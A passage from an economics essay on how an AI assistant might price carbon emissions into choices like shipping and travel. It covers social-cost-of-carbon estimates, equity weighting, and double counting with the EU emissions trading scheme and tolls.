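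Moore and colleagues then trained a machine-learning model on the published estimates and used it to predict what studies would find if they had the features and discount rates that experts prefer. The predictions have a mean of 283 dollars, a median of 185 and a 5%–95% range of 32 to 874. This method reweights existing studies and adds no new measurement of damage. Another way of combining the same evidence gave a mean of 633 dollars. The 283-dollar mean is a reasonable summary of a wide literature, but it is not the experts' view, since their own best estimates averaged 142 dollars, about half as much.

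*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026) estimates a much higher social cost of carbon. Earlier studies mostly compared each country's output in its hot and cool years, and found that a permanent rise of 1°C cuts output by 1% to 3%. Bilal and Känzig instead studied years when the whole planet, including the oceans, was unusually warm, and found a loss of more than 20%. Their explanation is that droughts, storms and other extremes depend more on global conditions than on a country's own temperature, and that comparisons between countries cancel out any effect that hits all of them at once.

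In the January 2026 version, this implies a social cost of carbon above 1,200 dollars, with a 95% interval of 399 to 2,015. The same model gives 149 dollars with local temperatures. The choice of temperature measure therefore makes an eightfold difference, more than moving the discount rate between 1.5% and 3% does in GIVE.

There are good reasons not to adopt 1,200 dollars outright. The world has only one temperature history, so anything else that happened in the warm years could distort the result. Bilal and Känzig reduce this concern by controlling for recessions, oil prices and interest rates, and they get similar answers for 1860–2019 and 1960–2019. But they have to assume that the effects of brief natural warm spells can be used to estimate those of permanent warming, and their method captures adaptation only imperfectly. Their results also imply that world income per person would be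 over 20% higher today without the warming since 1960, which is hard to believe but not absurd. A provider should probably still give the study some weight.

Other estimates are higher because they include more kinds of harm. Bastien-Olvera, Aburto-Oropeza and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for ocean impacts nearly doubles the social cost of carbon*, added losses to corals, mangroves, fisheries and seaports. In their model, these losses raise the total from 51 dollars to about 97, according to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Study Finds Ocean Impacts Nearly Double Economic Cost of Climate Change*. At a 2% discount rate, the ocean part alone is 168 dollars. Adding that to the EPA's 190 dollars would mix models with different assumptions about growth and warming, but its size suggests that leaving out ocean harms matters. James Rising, an economist who worked on Moore and colleagues'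 study but not on this one, told Eos that the method was convincing, although it used simple assumptions about how well money can replace the enjoyment of nature.

Marshall Burke and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that a tonne emitted in 1990 had done 180 dollars of damage by 2020 and will do another 1,840 by 2100, according to Nature Asia's *Economics* (2026). They infer the damage from the effect of warming on economic output, as Bilal and Känzig do. An assistant shouldn't use the sum of these figures as its price, because it is for a tonne emitted decades ago and includes harm that has already happened. Most of the estimated harm comes more than 30 years after the emission, which is why discounting matters so much.

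Confusing units can cause errors as large as some of these disagreements. Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, reports that raising pure impatience by one percentage point lowers the social cost by 112 dollars per tonne of carbon. This equals about 31 dollars per tonne of CO2, because a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2. A developer who uses a price per tonne of carbon as a penalty per tonne of CO2 would set the penalty almost four times too high.

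### Using the mean

Suppose a manufacturer asks her assistant to ship a machine part overseas. Air freight would get it there three weeks sooner, which is worth 250 dollars more to her than the extra freight charge, but it emits one tonne more CO2 than sea freight. Neither option carries a carbon tax. Air is the better choice only if the social cost of carbon is below 250 dollars a tonne.

The simplest rule is to use the mean. The penalty is linear, so when the extra tonnes *Δh* are known and *p* is uncertain, the expected advantage of air is

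$$E[\Delta B - p\,\Delta h] = \Delta B - E[p]\,\Delta h$$

Only the mean of the distribution of *p* matters. If *Δh* is also uncertain, its mean is enough too, provided that the errors in *p* and *Δh* are unrelated. They probably are, since an error in an airline's fuel data has nothing to do with how sensitive the climate is.

Even a large provider can safely assume that damage is linear in emissions, because nothing it ships will noticeably change the damage that the next tonne does. Google credits fuel-efficient routing with saving 3 million tonnes in 2025, which is less than 0.01% of the 41.6 billion tonnes that Scripps gives for the world's emissions in 2024.

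The part goes by air at the EPA's value of 190 dollars and at 185 dollars, the median of Moore and colleagues' distribution, but by sea at that distribution's mean of 283 dollars. Under their distribution, air is more likely than not to be the better choice, but sea has the higher expected score because wrongly choosing air loses far more than wrongly choosing sea.

The price should therefore include unlikely disasters. If there is a 99% chance that a tonne does 150 dollars of damage and a 1% chance that it does 10,000, the mean is about 249 dollars, of which 100 come from the unlikely case. An assistant that used the most probable value would leave out that 100 dollars. The same arithmetic applies to disputed studies. If a provider starts from 190 dollars and gives Bilal and Känzig's estimate of 1,200 a 10% chance of being right, its mean rises to 291, and the part goes by sea. Any chance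 above about 6% would change the choice.

A provider shouldn't add a risk margin to the social cost of carbon estimates from Rennert and colleagues or the EPA. Both estimates already give a dollar of damage more weight in futures where people are poorer, so a margin would count the same risk twice.

### Weitzman's catastrophic tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the mean might not exist. Scientists have to estimate the chance of extreme warming from limited data, which leaves a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. The value of a dollar to the people who suffer the worst outcomes rises quickly as they get poorer. If the value rises faster than the probability falls, the expected benefit of setting aside one more dollar for the future is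 infinite.

With Rennert and colleagues' *η* of 1.24, for example, a tenfold fall in consumption makes a dollar about 17 times as valuable. Suppose each further tenfold fall is one-fifth as likely as the one before. Each then adds about 3.5 times as much to the expected value of a dollar as the previous one, so the sum grows without limit. In Weitzman's model, the probabilities eventually fall even more slowly than this.

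Weitzman put a limit on the worst possible loss, similar to the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole, rather than conclude that society should spend everything it has on cutting emissions. He found that the answer depended heavily on that limit, and warned that a cost-benefit analysis may look precise when its result depends on an assumption about catastrophes that nobody can check.

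William Nordhaus, who created DICE, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. One is that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People's behaviour doesn't support this, since they accept small risks of death for modest gains. Nordhaus also argued that society could learn of a coming catastrophe in time to act. Robert Pindyck showed that if the value of an extra dollar has a limit, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. The theorem's reasoning would also justify unlimited spending on both asteroids and pandemics, which is impossible.

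These replies seem right about infinity, but they don't justify confidence in any particular mean. Moore and colleagues' tests suggest that published estimates have a finite mean but an infinite variance, so a few extreme results can change the average substantially even in a large sample. The tests also don't resolve Weitzman's argument, because few of the published models include climate tipping points.

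An assistant with an unlimited carbon price would be useless, because it would reject a drive to hospital if a bus emitted a few grams less. Somebody has to choose a limit, and choosing it openly is better than letting it depend on where a modeller happened to cut off the distribution.

### Rules that need less than a full distribution

The assistant can first check how far the carbon price is from the switching point, as with the driver's two routes. For the machine part, the switching point is 250 dollars a tonne. If air freight were worth only 20 dollars more to the manufacturer, sea would be the better choice under every central estimate above, even Barrage and Nordhaus's 50 dollars. If it were worth 3,000 dollars more, air would be the better choice even at the top of Bilal and Känzig's interval. But 250 dollars is in the disputed range, so the assistant needs another rule, or should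 show the user the trade-off and ask.

Minimising worst-case regret requires a range of prices but no probabilities. Regret is the difference between the chosen option's score and the score of the option that would have been best.

| True social cost (dollars a tonne) | Regret from air (dollars) | Regret from sea (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 200 |
| 190 | 0 | 60 |
| 283 | 33 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 950 | 0 |

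The worst regret is 950 dollars for air and 200 for sea, so this rule picks sea. With only two options, the rule amounts to using the midpoint between the lowest and highest prices, here 625 dollars. That price therefore depends only on the two most extreme studies. If the provider leaves out Bilal and Känzig, the midpoint falls to about 167 dollars and the part goes by air. Giving a doubtful study a small probability seems more sensible than having to either ignore it or let it set the price.

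A provider could limit how far the price moves by promising to keep it between, say, 100 and 400 dollars a tonne. If it otherwise copied the US government, the price would have been 100 dollars in Trump's first term and would be again now, and the part would go by air. If it copied the latest prominent study, the ceiling would reduce Bilal and Känzig's 1,200 dollars to 400, and the part would go by sea. The choice would still depend on which source the provider copied, but users would know that the assistant will never give up more than 400 dollars of their benefit to avoid a tonne, and the harm to other people would never be priced at zero.

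The ceiling should apply to the final price, not to each possible outcome. In the example with a 1% chance of 10,000 dollars of damage, capping that outcome at 400 dollars would lower the mean from 249 dollars to about 153. The provider would have removed most of the disaster's contribution to the price, even though the uncapped mean was already well below the ceiling.

The last rule is to revise the price on a schedule, so that it doesn't jump with every new paper or election. Some of the changes can be automatic. In the EPA model that Gae and Dayaratna reran, the mean at a 2% discount rate rises from 191 dollars for a tonne emitted in 2020 to 233 for one emitted in 2030, or about 2% a year before inflation. A provider that started at 190 dollars and followed that path would charge about 214 in 2026 and send the part by air. Its price would pass 250 dollars in 2034, and it would switch to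 sea even without new research. At scheduled reviews every few years, the provider could also reconsider how much weight to give each study.

Combining a mean that gives disputed studies some weight, a published ceiling, and reviews on fixed dates looks better than using any one of these rules alone. On the evidence so far, that mean is probably above 250 dollars, so the machine part should go by sea, though the margin is not wide. Scheduled revision works well for shipments because next year's parts can be sent another way, but it works less well when an assistant helps someone choose a gas boiler that will run for 20 years. The assistant should price the boiler's 2040 emissions at the price the provider expects for 2040, because replacing the boiler after a review would be expensive.

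## Weighting harm to poorer people in Germany's climate damage figures

Estimates of the social cost of carbon are usually calculated by adding up losses in dollars, regardless of who bears them. A flood that destroys a 5,000-dollar house therefore counts for a hundredth as much as one that destroys a 500,000-dollar house, even if each family loses everything it owns. The German Environment Agency corrects for this with equity weights, multipliers that make a dollar of loss count for more when a poorer person bears it.

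The agency's table, *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2024), put the damage from a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2024 at 300 euros if the welfare of future generations counts for 1% less each year, and at 880 euros if it counts fully. The current method document, Eser, Matthey and Bünger's *Handbook on Environmental Value Factors* (2025), raises these figures to 350 and 1,000 euros for a tonne emitted in 2026.

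### Deriving the weight

The weight rests on the idea that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Economists often describe this with the utility function

$$u(y) = \frac{y^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

where *y* is income and *η*, as in Ramsey's formula for the discount rate, sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value. When *η* is 1, the function is ln *y* instead. In both cases the value of one more dollar is the slope, *y*^(−*η*). Dividing the value of a dollar to the victim by its value to someone with a reference income gives the weight:

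$$w = \frac{y^{-\eta}}{y_{\text{ref}}^{-\eta}} = \left(\frac{y_{\text{ref}}}{y}\right)^{\eta}$$

Suppose the victim lives on 2,000 dollars a year and the reference income is 40,000, which is 20 times as much. A loss of one dollar then counts as 20 dollars when *η* is 1 and about 89 when *η* is 1.5. When *η* is 0, a dollar counts the same regardless of the victim's income.

A higher *η* gives more weight to poorer people today, but it also raises the discount rate, which gives less weight to people in a richer future. In *Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon*, Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) increased *η* from zero in the GIVE model. The social cost of carbon at first fell, because future generations are likely to be richer, and then rose as the weight on poorer countries became more important.

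### What the German agency does

Eser and colleagues also use GIVE. They multiply the damage in each part of the world by the ratio of average income in Germany to average income there, which is the formula with *η* equal to 1. This values the damage as if the whole world were as rich as Germany, so if people in a country earn a tenth of what Germans earn, their losses count ten times as much.

Prest and colleagues found that an *η* of 1 multiplies GIVE's estimate by roughly four when US income is the reference. The multiple should be somewhat smaller with German income as the reference, but weighting probably still accounts for more than half of the 350 euros.

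There is a good argument for an *η* of 1 when the harm is death. Without weights, GIVE values a death in a country with a tenth of US income at a tenth of an American death. An *η* of 1 gives the death in the poorer country a weight of ten, so the two count equally. With an *η* of 1.4, the weight would be 25 and it would count two and a half times as much as the American death, which is hard to defend. If a damage estimate already uses one value for every life, weighting it would adjust for income twice.

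Weighting damage by a country's average income can understate the harm to its poorer people. If half of a country's people earn 18,000 dollars and half earn 2,000, the average income is 10,000, which gives a weight of 4 against a reference of 40,000. If a storm costs each person the same amount, weighting each person separately gives 2.2 for the richer half and 20 for the poorer half, or about 11 on average. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol found a similar effect at a larger scale in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, where adding up national instead of regional damage could more than double the estimate. The German figures also ignore income differences within Germany.

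### German or world-average income as the reference

The choice of reference income can change the price even more than the choice of *η*. In an invented example, a tonne of CO2 does 60 dollars of damage in a country where the average income is 40,000 dollars, 40 dollars in one where it is 10,000, and 20 dollars in one where it is 2,000.

| Reference income (dollars) | Price with *η* = 1 (dollars a tonne) | Price with *η* = 1.5 (dollars a tonne) |
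|---|---|---|
| No weights | 120 | 120 |
| 40,000 | 620 | 2,169 |
| 10,000 | 155 | 271 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 24 |

Anthoff and colleagues found that real estimates can differ by a factor of about a hundred for this reason. At market exchange rates, German income per person is roughly four times the world average. Using the world average as the reference would therefore cut the German figures for 2026 from 350 and 1,000 euros to about 88 and 250.

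The lower figures reflect a different choice of reference, not less concern for poor people. Prest and colleagues compare this choice to a choice of unit, because it can't change a decision as long as every cost and benefit is weighted with the same reference. The 350 euros are measured in euros to an average German, and the 88 in euros to someone with the world's average income. A developer who subtracts 88 euros from a benefit that an average German user values in her own euros mixes the two units and undercounts the harm by a factor of four.

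In *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, Anthoff and Tol (2007) object that standard equity weights are inappropriate for a national government because they don't value damage at home at its domestic value. In the table, a reference income of 10,000 dollars reduces the richest country's 60-dollar loss to 15 dollars. Germany avoids this by using its own income as the reference.

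### Official weights in the United States and Britain

In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance to US agencies on analysing regulations, to allow income weights. An agency that used them had to apply them to all costs and benefits, and could present the weighted result either as its main analysis or as a check on an unweighted one.

| | Reference income | *η* | Weight at half the reference | Weight at a twentieth |
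|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Environment Agency | German average | 1.0 | 2.0 | 20 |
| UK Treasury | UK median | 1.3 | 2.5 | 49 |
| US guidance, 2023 | US median | 1.4 | 2.6 | 66 |

Most US regulations mainly affect Americans, half of whom would get a weight above one and half a weight below. But climate damage affects people worldwide, and roughly 90% of them have incomes below the American median, so nearly all the weights are above one. Prest and colleagues calculated that the US weights would multiply GIVE's social cost of carbon by nearly eight. The weighted price was about 400 dollars a tonne with a time preference of 1.5% a year and more than 1,300 dollars with 0.1%. The EPA's figure of 190 dollars doesn't use these weights.

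The guidance had little time to take effect. It applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, and the White House rescinded it on 12 February 2025. An economist who worked at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024 took part in the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, and describes it in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025). *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025), issued in April by the budget director, Russell Vought, revoked a companion circular with the same weights.

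Britain still uses weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guidance on appraising public spending, sets the exponent at 1.3 and adjusts household incomes for family size. Analysts who apply the weights must also show the unweighted results alongside the weighted ones. But the Green Book defines social value as value to UK residents, so its weights are meant for comparisons between British households, not for comparing them with flood victims abroad.

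The Treasury also uses a different *η* for discounting. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets it at 1.0, based on estimates between 1.0 and 1.5. Nothing in the formula explains why an extra pound should lose value faster between two people alive today than between two generations. A provider that prices carbon should probably use one *η* for both, or explain why it doesn't.

### Leaving poverty to taxes and transfers

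Many economists think analysts should add up dollars without weighting them and leave inequality to taxes and benefits. Suppose a rule costs a rich person 15 dollars and saves one dollar for someone who lives on 2,000 dollars a year. If the analyst gives the poorer person's dollar a weight of 20, the benefit counts as 20 dollars and the rule passes. But both people would be better off if the government dropped the rule and moved 5 dollars from the rich person to the poor one. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that the nine reviewers of the draft US guidance mostly thought its approach to distribution was ill-advised.

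This argument depends on the 5 dollars reaching the person who needs them. A government can arrange that within its own borders, at some cost, but Prest and colleagues note that compensation is rare in practice. Eser and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect immediate compensation between regions or generations. No tax office collects from a German driver in 2026 to pay a farmer in Malawi who loses a harvest in 2060. The argument for relying on transfers is therefore fairly strong for traffic delay within one city but weak for carbon. A penalty term can't fund the missing compensation because it collects no money.

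If polluters did compensate their victims, the weights would count the same harm twice, and Eser and colleagues agree that the weights would then be unnecessary. A victim who loses one dollar and immediately gets one dollar back has no loss left to weight. If she gets back only 60 cents, the remaining 40 cents still count as 8 dollars at a weight of 20. A carbon tax doesn't remove the need for weights if the revenue is spent on German railways, because victims in Malawi receive none of it.

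### Weighting the assistant's own users

An assistant that weights harm to victims by their income has to weight benefits to its users by income too. Otherwise it would subtract harm in one unit from benefit in another. The objection is that this favours poor users and penalises rich ones.

Suppose three Germans ask their assistants whether to drive to a family reunion or take the train. Driving adds 200 kg of CO2, which costs 70 euros at 350 euros a tonne. Each would pay up to 100 euros more to drive. The reference income is 40,000 euros and *η* is 1.

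| User's income (euros) | Weight | Weighted benefit of driving (euros) | Score after the 70-euro penalty | Choice | Carbon price in the user's own euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 | 200 | 130 | Drive | 175 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 100 | 30 | Drive | 350 |
| 80,000 | 0.5 | 50 | −20 | Train | 700 |

Without user weights, all three users would drive. With them, the richest user has to take the train, although she is willing to pay as much to drive as the other two. The objection is therefore correct when measured in money.

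But 100 euros is a quarter of what the poorest user earns in a week and only a sixteenth of what the richest earns, so if both would pay that much to drive, the richest probably cares less about driving. Suppose instead that driving saves each user four hours, and that people value their time in proportion to their income. The three would then pay 50, 100 and 200 euros to drive. Without user weights, the assistant sends only the poorest user by train, but with them each benefit comes to 100 euros and all three drive. At an *η* of 1, weighting users therefore has the same effect as valuing everyone's time equally, which also seemed the safer default for slower routes. If the value of time rises more slowly than income, or if *η* is above 1, the weights favour poorer users.

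The case for weighting users is much stronger across borders. Suppose someone who lives on 2,000 euros a year asks for the same advice. If the assistant weights only the harm to victims, it counts the full 70 euros against her trip, nearly 13 days of her income. A weight meant to protect poor people would then make a poor user give up more than she can afford to avoid a tonne. If the assistant also weights her benefit, it counts the 200 kg as a cost of 3.50 euros at her income.

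Applying this to individuals would be difficult because the assistant would have to know each user's income, which many people would rather not disclose and some would understate to get a lower carbon price. Weighting would be harder still for business users, because the gain from a cheaper shipment may go to the owner, the staff or the customers. The UK Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which benefits pass from one market into others.

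A provider could instead assume that every user earns her country's average income, as the German agency does for victims. It would then charge 350 euros a tonne in Germany and about 88 euros in a country with the world's average income. An American and a Canadian would face different prices, as they would under figures that count only domestic damage. That was a reason to reject those figures, but here the assistant counts the harm to every victim in full, and the price differs only because a euro is worth more to some users than to others. The main flaw is that a wealthy user in a poor country would get a price meant for her poorer neighbours. That still seems better than charging those neighbours the German price or asking every user for proof of income.

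## Double counting and national prices when an assistant books a flight

An assistant with a good estimate of the damage from a tonne of CO2 can still count part of that damage twice. The fare for a flight from Paris to Barcelona includes the cost of EU emissions permits, which lowers *B(a)*. If the assistant also subtracts the full damage from the flight's CO2, it counts both the permit cost and the harm that the permits were meant to pay for. A flight from Paris to New York needs no EU permit, so an assistant that applied the same discount to the damage from both flights would subtract too little for the New York flight.

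Suppose a woman in Paris asks her assistant to choose between these two flights and the train to Barcelona for a week's holiday. The permit rules and prices are real, but they apply to airlines and their passengers, so using them inside an assistant is an analogy.

### Which flights need an EU permit

The EU Emissions Trading System caps the total emissions of power plants, factories and airlines, which must hand in one permit for each tonne of CO2 they emit. Governments auction some permits and give others away, and companies can trade them. According to *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, a page from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), the scheme covers flights within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and flights from there to Switzerland or the UK.

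An assistant has to check each leg of a trip, because a flight from Paris to London needs an EU permit but the flight back falls under Britain's scheme. A flight from Madrid to Tenerife needs no permit, because the EU exempts flights between a country and its own outermost regions.

The rules may also change soon. The law limits the scheme to these routes only until the start of 2027, according to the European Commission. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026), the Commission proposed in July 2026 to keep the limit through 2028 and then add some flights to nearby countries from 2029 to 2032. The added flights would be those ending within 5,000 km of Frankfurt. A flight from Paris to Dubai would need a permit but one to New York would not, and the scheme would cover about 59% of the emissions from flights leaving Europe, according to the campaign group T&E's *What the 2026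 ETS review means for transport*. The European Parliament and member states can still amend the proposal.

Governments auctioned 589 million permits in 2025 for 43.2 billion euros, or about 73 euros each, according to *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), a report by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. The market price reached 90 euros in January 2026 and fell to 64 in March. By 10 April it was back at about 73, according to S&P Global's *European carbon prices hover near Eur73/mt as policy jitters ease* (2026). Airlines received some permits free until the end of 2025, but using a free permit still cost an airline the money it could have made by selling it.

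### The residual price under a tax and under a cap

Under a tax of *t* euros on a tonne that does *D* euros of damage, the residual price is simply

$$p = D - t$$

The tax isn't a loss to society, because the government can spend it. The user's payment and the penalty together equal *D*, the full external cost.

A cap is harder because one company's saving lets another company emit more. Airlines have bought 248 million more permits than their own sector's supply since 2012, according to an estimate by the think tank Sandbag, so a tonne saved in the air can free a permit for a power plant or a factory. Let *P* be the permit price and *f* the fraction of a saved tonne that nobody else emits. If the woman flies and adds one tonne, total emissions rise by only *f* tonnes, which do *fD* of damage. Other companies make up the remaining 1 − *f* by emitting less. This costs them about *P* per tonne,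 because they would already have made any cuts that cost less than a permit. The flight therefore costs other people *fD* + (1 − *f*)*P*, and she has already paid *P* through her fare. The residual price is

$$p = fD + (1-f)P - P = f\,(D - P)$$

If *f* is 1, the permit works like a tax. If *f* is 0, the residual price is zero, because her fare has paid another company to cut its emissions enough to offset her flight.

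The German Environment Agency's weighted figure for the damage from a tonne emitted in 2024 is 300 euros. With *D* at 300 euros and the permit price *P* at 73, the residual price is zero when *f* is 0, 113.50 euros when *f* is 0.5 and 227 euros when *f* is 1. Subtracting an unweighted permit price from a weighted damage figure is reasonable here because most of the permit money goes to European governments, whose residents have incomes fairly close to the German average.

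### The reserve that cancels surplus permits

Under a fixed cap, *f* is zero because every permit eventually gets used. If one company emits a tonne less, another can emit a tonne more. Economists call this the waterbed effect. The EU scheme worked this way before 2018, as Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2020) explain. The scheme now has a Market Stability Reserve, which can cancel some of the permits that companies leave unused.

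Suppose the woman takes the train and her airline needs fewer permits. Another company may buy the freed permits and use them within the year. If not, they are still in circulation when the Commission makes its annual count of the surplus. The surplus for 2025 was 1,023 million permits, so the Commission will auction 190 million fewer permits between September 2026 and August 2027 and put them into the reserve, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026). Those 190 million are exactly the surplus above 833 million, so at this level one more unused permit puts one more permit into the reserve. If the reserve holds more than a set number of permits, those above it lapse.

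If a freed permit has a 60% chance of being unused at the count, and a permit that enters the reserve has a 50% chance of lapsing, then *f* is 0.3. Both chances are invented, and the real ones depend on rules that keep changing. The limit on the reserve has been 400 million permits, and more than 3 billion have lapsed since 2023. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reported that governments and Parliament agreed in October 2026 to raise the limit to 700 million. Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*.

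A higher limit lowers *f*, because fewer of the permits in the reserve are cancelled. The Commission had wanted to stop cancelling permits altogether so that the reserve could release more of them in the next decade, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. At a 2% discount rate, delaying a tonne of emissions until 2040 barely reduces the present value of the damage, because the EPA's social cost of carbon also rises by about 2% a year.

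The Commission's July proposal would lower *f* further. When the surplus is large, the reserve takes in 24% of it each year, and the proposal would halve this to 12%, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). A permit that stays unused for three counts has a 56% chance of leaving the market at the 24% rate and a 32% chance at the 12% rate.

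Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Understanding overlapping policies*, describe the reformed scheme as a "punctured" waterbed, in which extra cuts can reduce total emissions. They add a second reason why a saved tonne may reappear. If the Netherlands taxes its power plants, Dutch companies may import electricity from plants elsewhere in the EU that emit just as much. No permits are freed, so the tax does nothing for the climate whatever the reserve does, as *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021), a later version of the work, points out. Combining the two effects gives

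$$f = (1 - L)(1 - W)$$

where *L* is the share of the saving that other companies or customers in the same market cancel out, and *W* is the share of a freed permit that somebody eventually uses. An airline that discounts the woman's empty seat and sells it to someone else raises *L*. If *L* is 0.25 and *W* is 0.5, then *f* is 0.375.

The fraction can also be below 0 or above 1. Perino and colleagues find that some policies bring additional cuts elsewhere in the system while others raise total emissions, depending on their design, location and timing. If a large provider announces that its assistants will steer people away from flights in the 2030s, companies may expect permits to be cheap then and use more of them now. That would shrink today's surplus, so fewer permits would lapse.

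Political effects probably raise *f* a little, because lower demand for permits would ease the pressure to loosen the cap. The Commission linked high energy prices to its plan to stop cancelling permits. But nobody can calculate the political effect of a holiday booking. The rules changed in 2023 and again in 2026, so a provider shouldn't take *f* from an older study. It would do better to test whether the choice depends on *f*.

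### Choosing the holiday

The emissions and benefits in this table are invented. The emissions are for the return trip, and the benefits are what the woman would gain after paying the fare. The train's electricity comes from power plants in the EU scheme, so the same residual price applies to it. The airline buys no EU permits for the New York flight, so the assistant prices that flight's emissions at the full 300 euros a tonne.

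| | Train to Barcelona | Flight to Barcelona | Flight to New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 (kilograms) | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Benefit to the user (euros) | 300 | 330 | 560 |
| Score if *f* = 0 | 300 | 330 | 260 |
| Score if *f* = 0.5 | 299 | 307 | 260 |
| Score if *f* = 1 | 298 | 285 | 260 |
| Score if every tonne costs 300 euros | 297 | 270 | 260 |

New York is the best choice without a penalty and the worst with one, whatever *f* is. The choice between the train and the short flight changes when *f* is about 0.7. Double counting makes the flight look worse than it is. If the flight to Barcelona were worth 350 euros to her instead of 330, it would beat the train even with *f* at 1, but an assistant that ignored the permits in the fare would still choose the train.

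These scores leave out contrails and gases other than CO2. Together, those accounted for 66% of aviation's net warming effect in 2018, according to a study that the European Commission cites. Airlines have had to monitor these effects on European routes since 2025, but they don't need permits for them. Neither the permit price nor *f* applies to this part of the harm, so the assistant should charge for all of it.

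If contrails and other gases do as much damage as the flight's CO2, that damage adds another 60 euros to the flight's cost, and the train is the better choice even when *f* is 0. Half as much damage would make the two options tie. The 66% corresponds to a much higher ratio, but it compares contrails, which disappear within hours, with CO2 that has built up over decades. The ratio for one flight depends on the weather, the route and how many years of warming the analyst counts. The train still looks like the better choice here, and the assistant can conclude that without knowing *f*.

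The New York flight may carry some public charge. Under CORSIA, a scheme run by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, airlines buy credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere, but only to offset international emissions above 85% of their 2019 level. The scheme covers about 60% of CO2 from international flights, according to an industry group quoted by Euronews (2026). Suppose an extra tonne obliges the airline to buy credits for 0.2 tonnes. The damage then falls from 300 euros to 240 if every credit represents a real cut, but stays at 300 if none do.

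The Commission concluded in July that CORSIA was still too weak, and it proposed widening the EU scheme partly for that reason. ICAO (2026) objected that this would duplicate its own measure. The Commission's proposal lets airlines deduct what they pay under CORSIA from what they owe the EU. A residual price uses the same method, which here one public authority applies to another's charge.

### Cancelling permits instead of flights

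The woman could also go to New York and buy EU permits to cancel. Under a fixed cap, cancelling one permit cuts emissions by a tonne for 73 euros. But if *f* is above zero, part of that permit might have lapsed anyway, so cancelling it only cuts emissions by 1 − *f* tonnes. The cost per tonne is then

$$\frac{P}{1-f}$$

This is 146 euros when *f* is 0.5, and it grows without limit as *f* approaches 1. Cancelling permits therefore works best when avoiding a flight within Europe does the least good.

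With *f* at 0.5, two permits would offset the CO2 from her New York flight for 146 euros. After that cost, the trip would still be worth 414 euros to her, more than either trip to Barcelona. Contrails would add to the cost. With *f* at 0.9, the permits would cost 730 euros, more than the trip is worth to her. An assistant shouldn't spend her money this way without asking, but it could offer the option, which a penalty term that only ranks the three trips would leave out.

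Offering options works only if people understand them. *Effects of emissions labels on consumer choice of lower-emission flights* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,000 people chose holidays on a mock booking site. Showing each flight's emissions had no effect on their choices. Labels that compared a flight with others raised the share of people choosing low-emission flights by 4 to 6 percentage points, but two in three participants misunderstood what the flight was being compared with. When asked to find the lowest-emission flight, some chose long-haul flights because the label showed a large relative reduction. It might be clearer to show, in euros, the permit cost already in the fare and the remaining harm as separate amounts, though the experiment didn't test this.

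### New York's congestion charge

The same deduction applies to a road toll. In January 2025, New York introduced a daytime congestion charge of $9 for most cars entering Manhattan south of 60th Street.

Suppose a driver's trip within the zone took 20 minutes before the toll and would take 10 on empty streets. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, she delays other people by four times her own delay, or 40 minutes in total. At 20 dollars an hour, that is worth 13.33 dollars. With the 10% rise in speeds from Cook and colleagues' draft results, her trip takes 18.2 minutes and she delays others by 32.7 minutes, worth 10.91 dollars. The residual price is therefore 1.91 dollars:

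$$10.91 - 9.00 = 1.91$$

An assistant that used traffic data from before the toll would calculate 4.33 dollars, more than twice as much. Deducting the toll isn't enough, because the toll also reduces the damage that one more car does.

The assistant also needs to know which trips the toll affects. New York charges a car only once a day. If the driver has already paid that morning and asks whether to drive to a second appointment in the zone, the toll doesn't affect her decision, so the residual price of the second trip is the full 10.91 dollars.

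The assistant can deduct a toll only once. If the first trip also emits 5 kg of CO2, worth 95 cents at 190 dollars a tonne, the two harms total 11.86 dollars, and subtracting the 9-dollar toll leaves a residual of 2.86. Deducting 9 dollars from the delay and another 95 cents from the carbon would charge her too little. If another driver takes the space she leaves on the road, only a fraction *f* of the saving remains, so the residual price becomes *f*(*D* − *t*), as it does for permits.

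Late at night, a toll can exceed the cost of the delay a car causes, which makes the residual price negative. The assistant would then have to encourage the driver to make trips she doesn't think are worth the toll. In theory this corrects an excessive charge, since the city gains the money she loses. But it seems better to keep the residual price from going below zero, because few people would want an assistant that tries to raise revenue from them, even if they may accept one that sometimes protects strangers at their expense.

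### Carbon prices around the world

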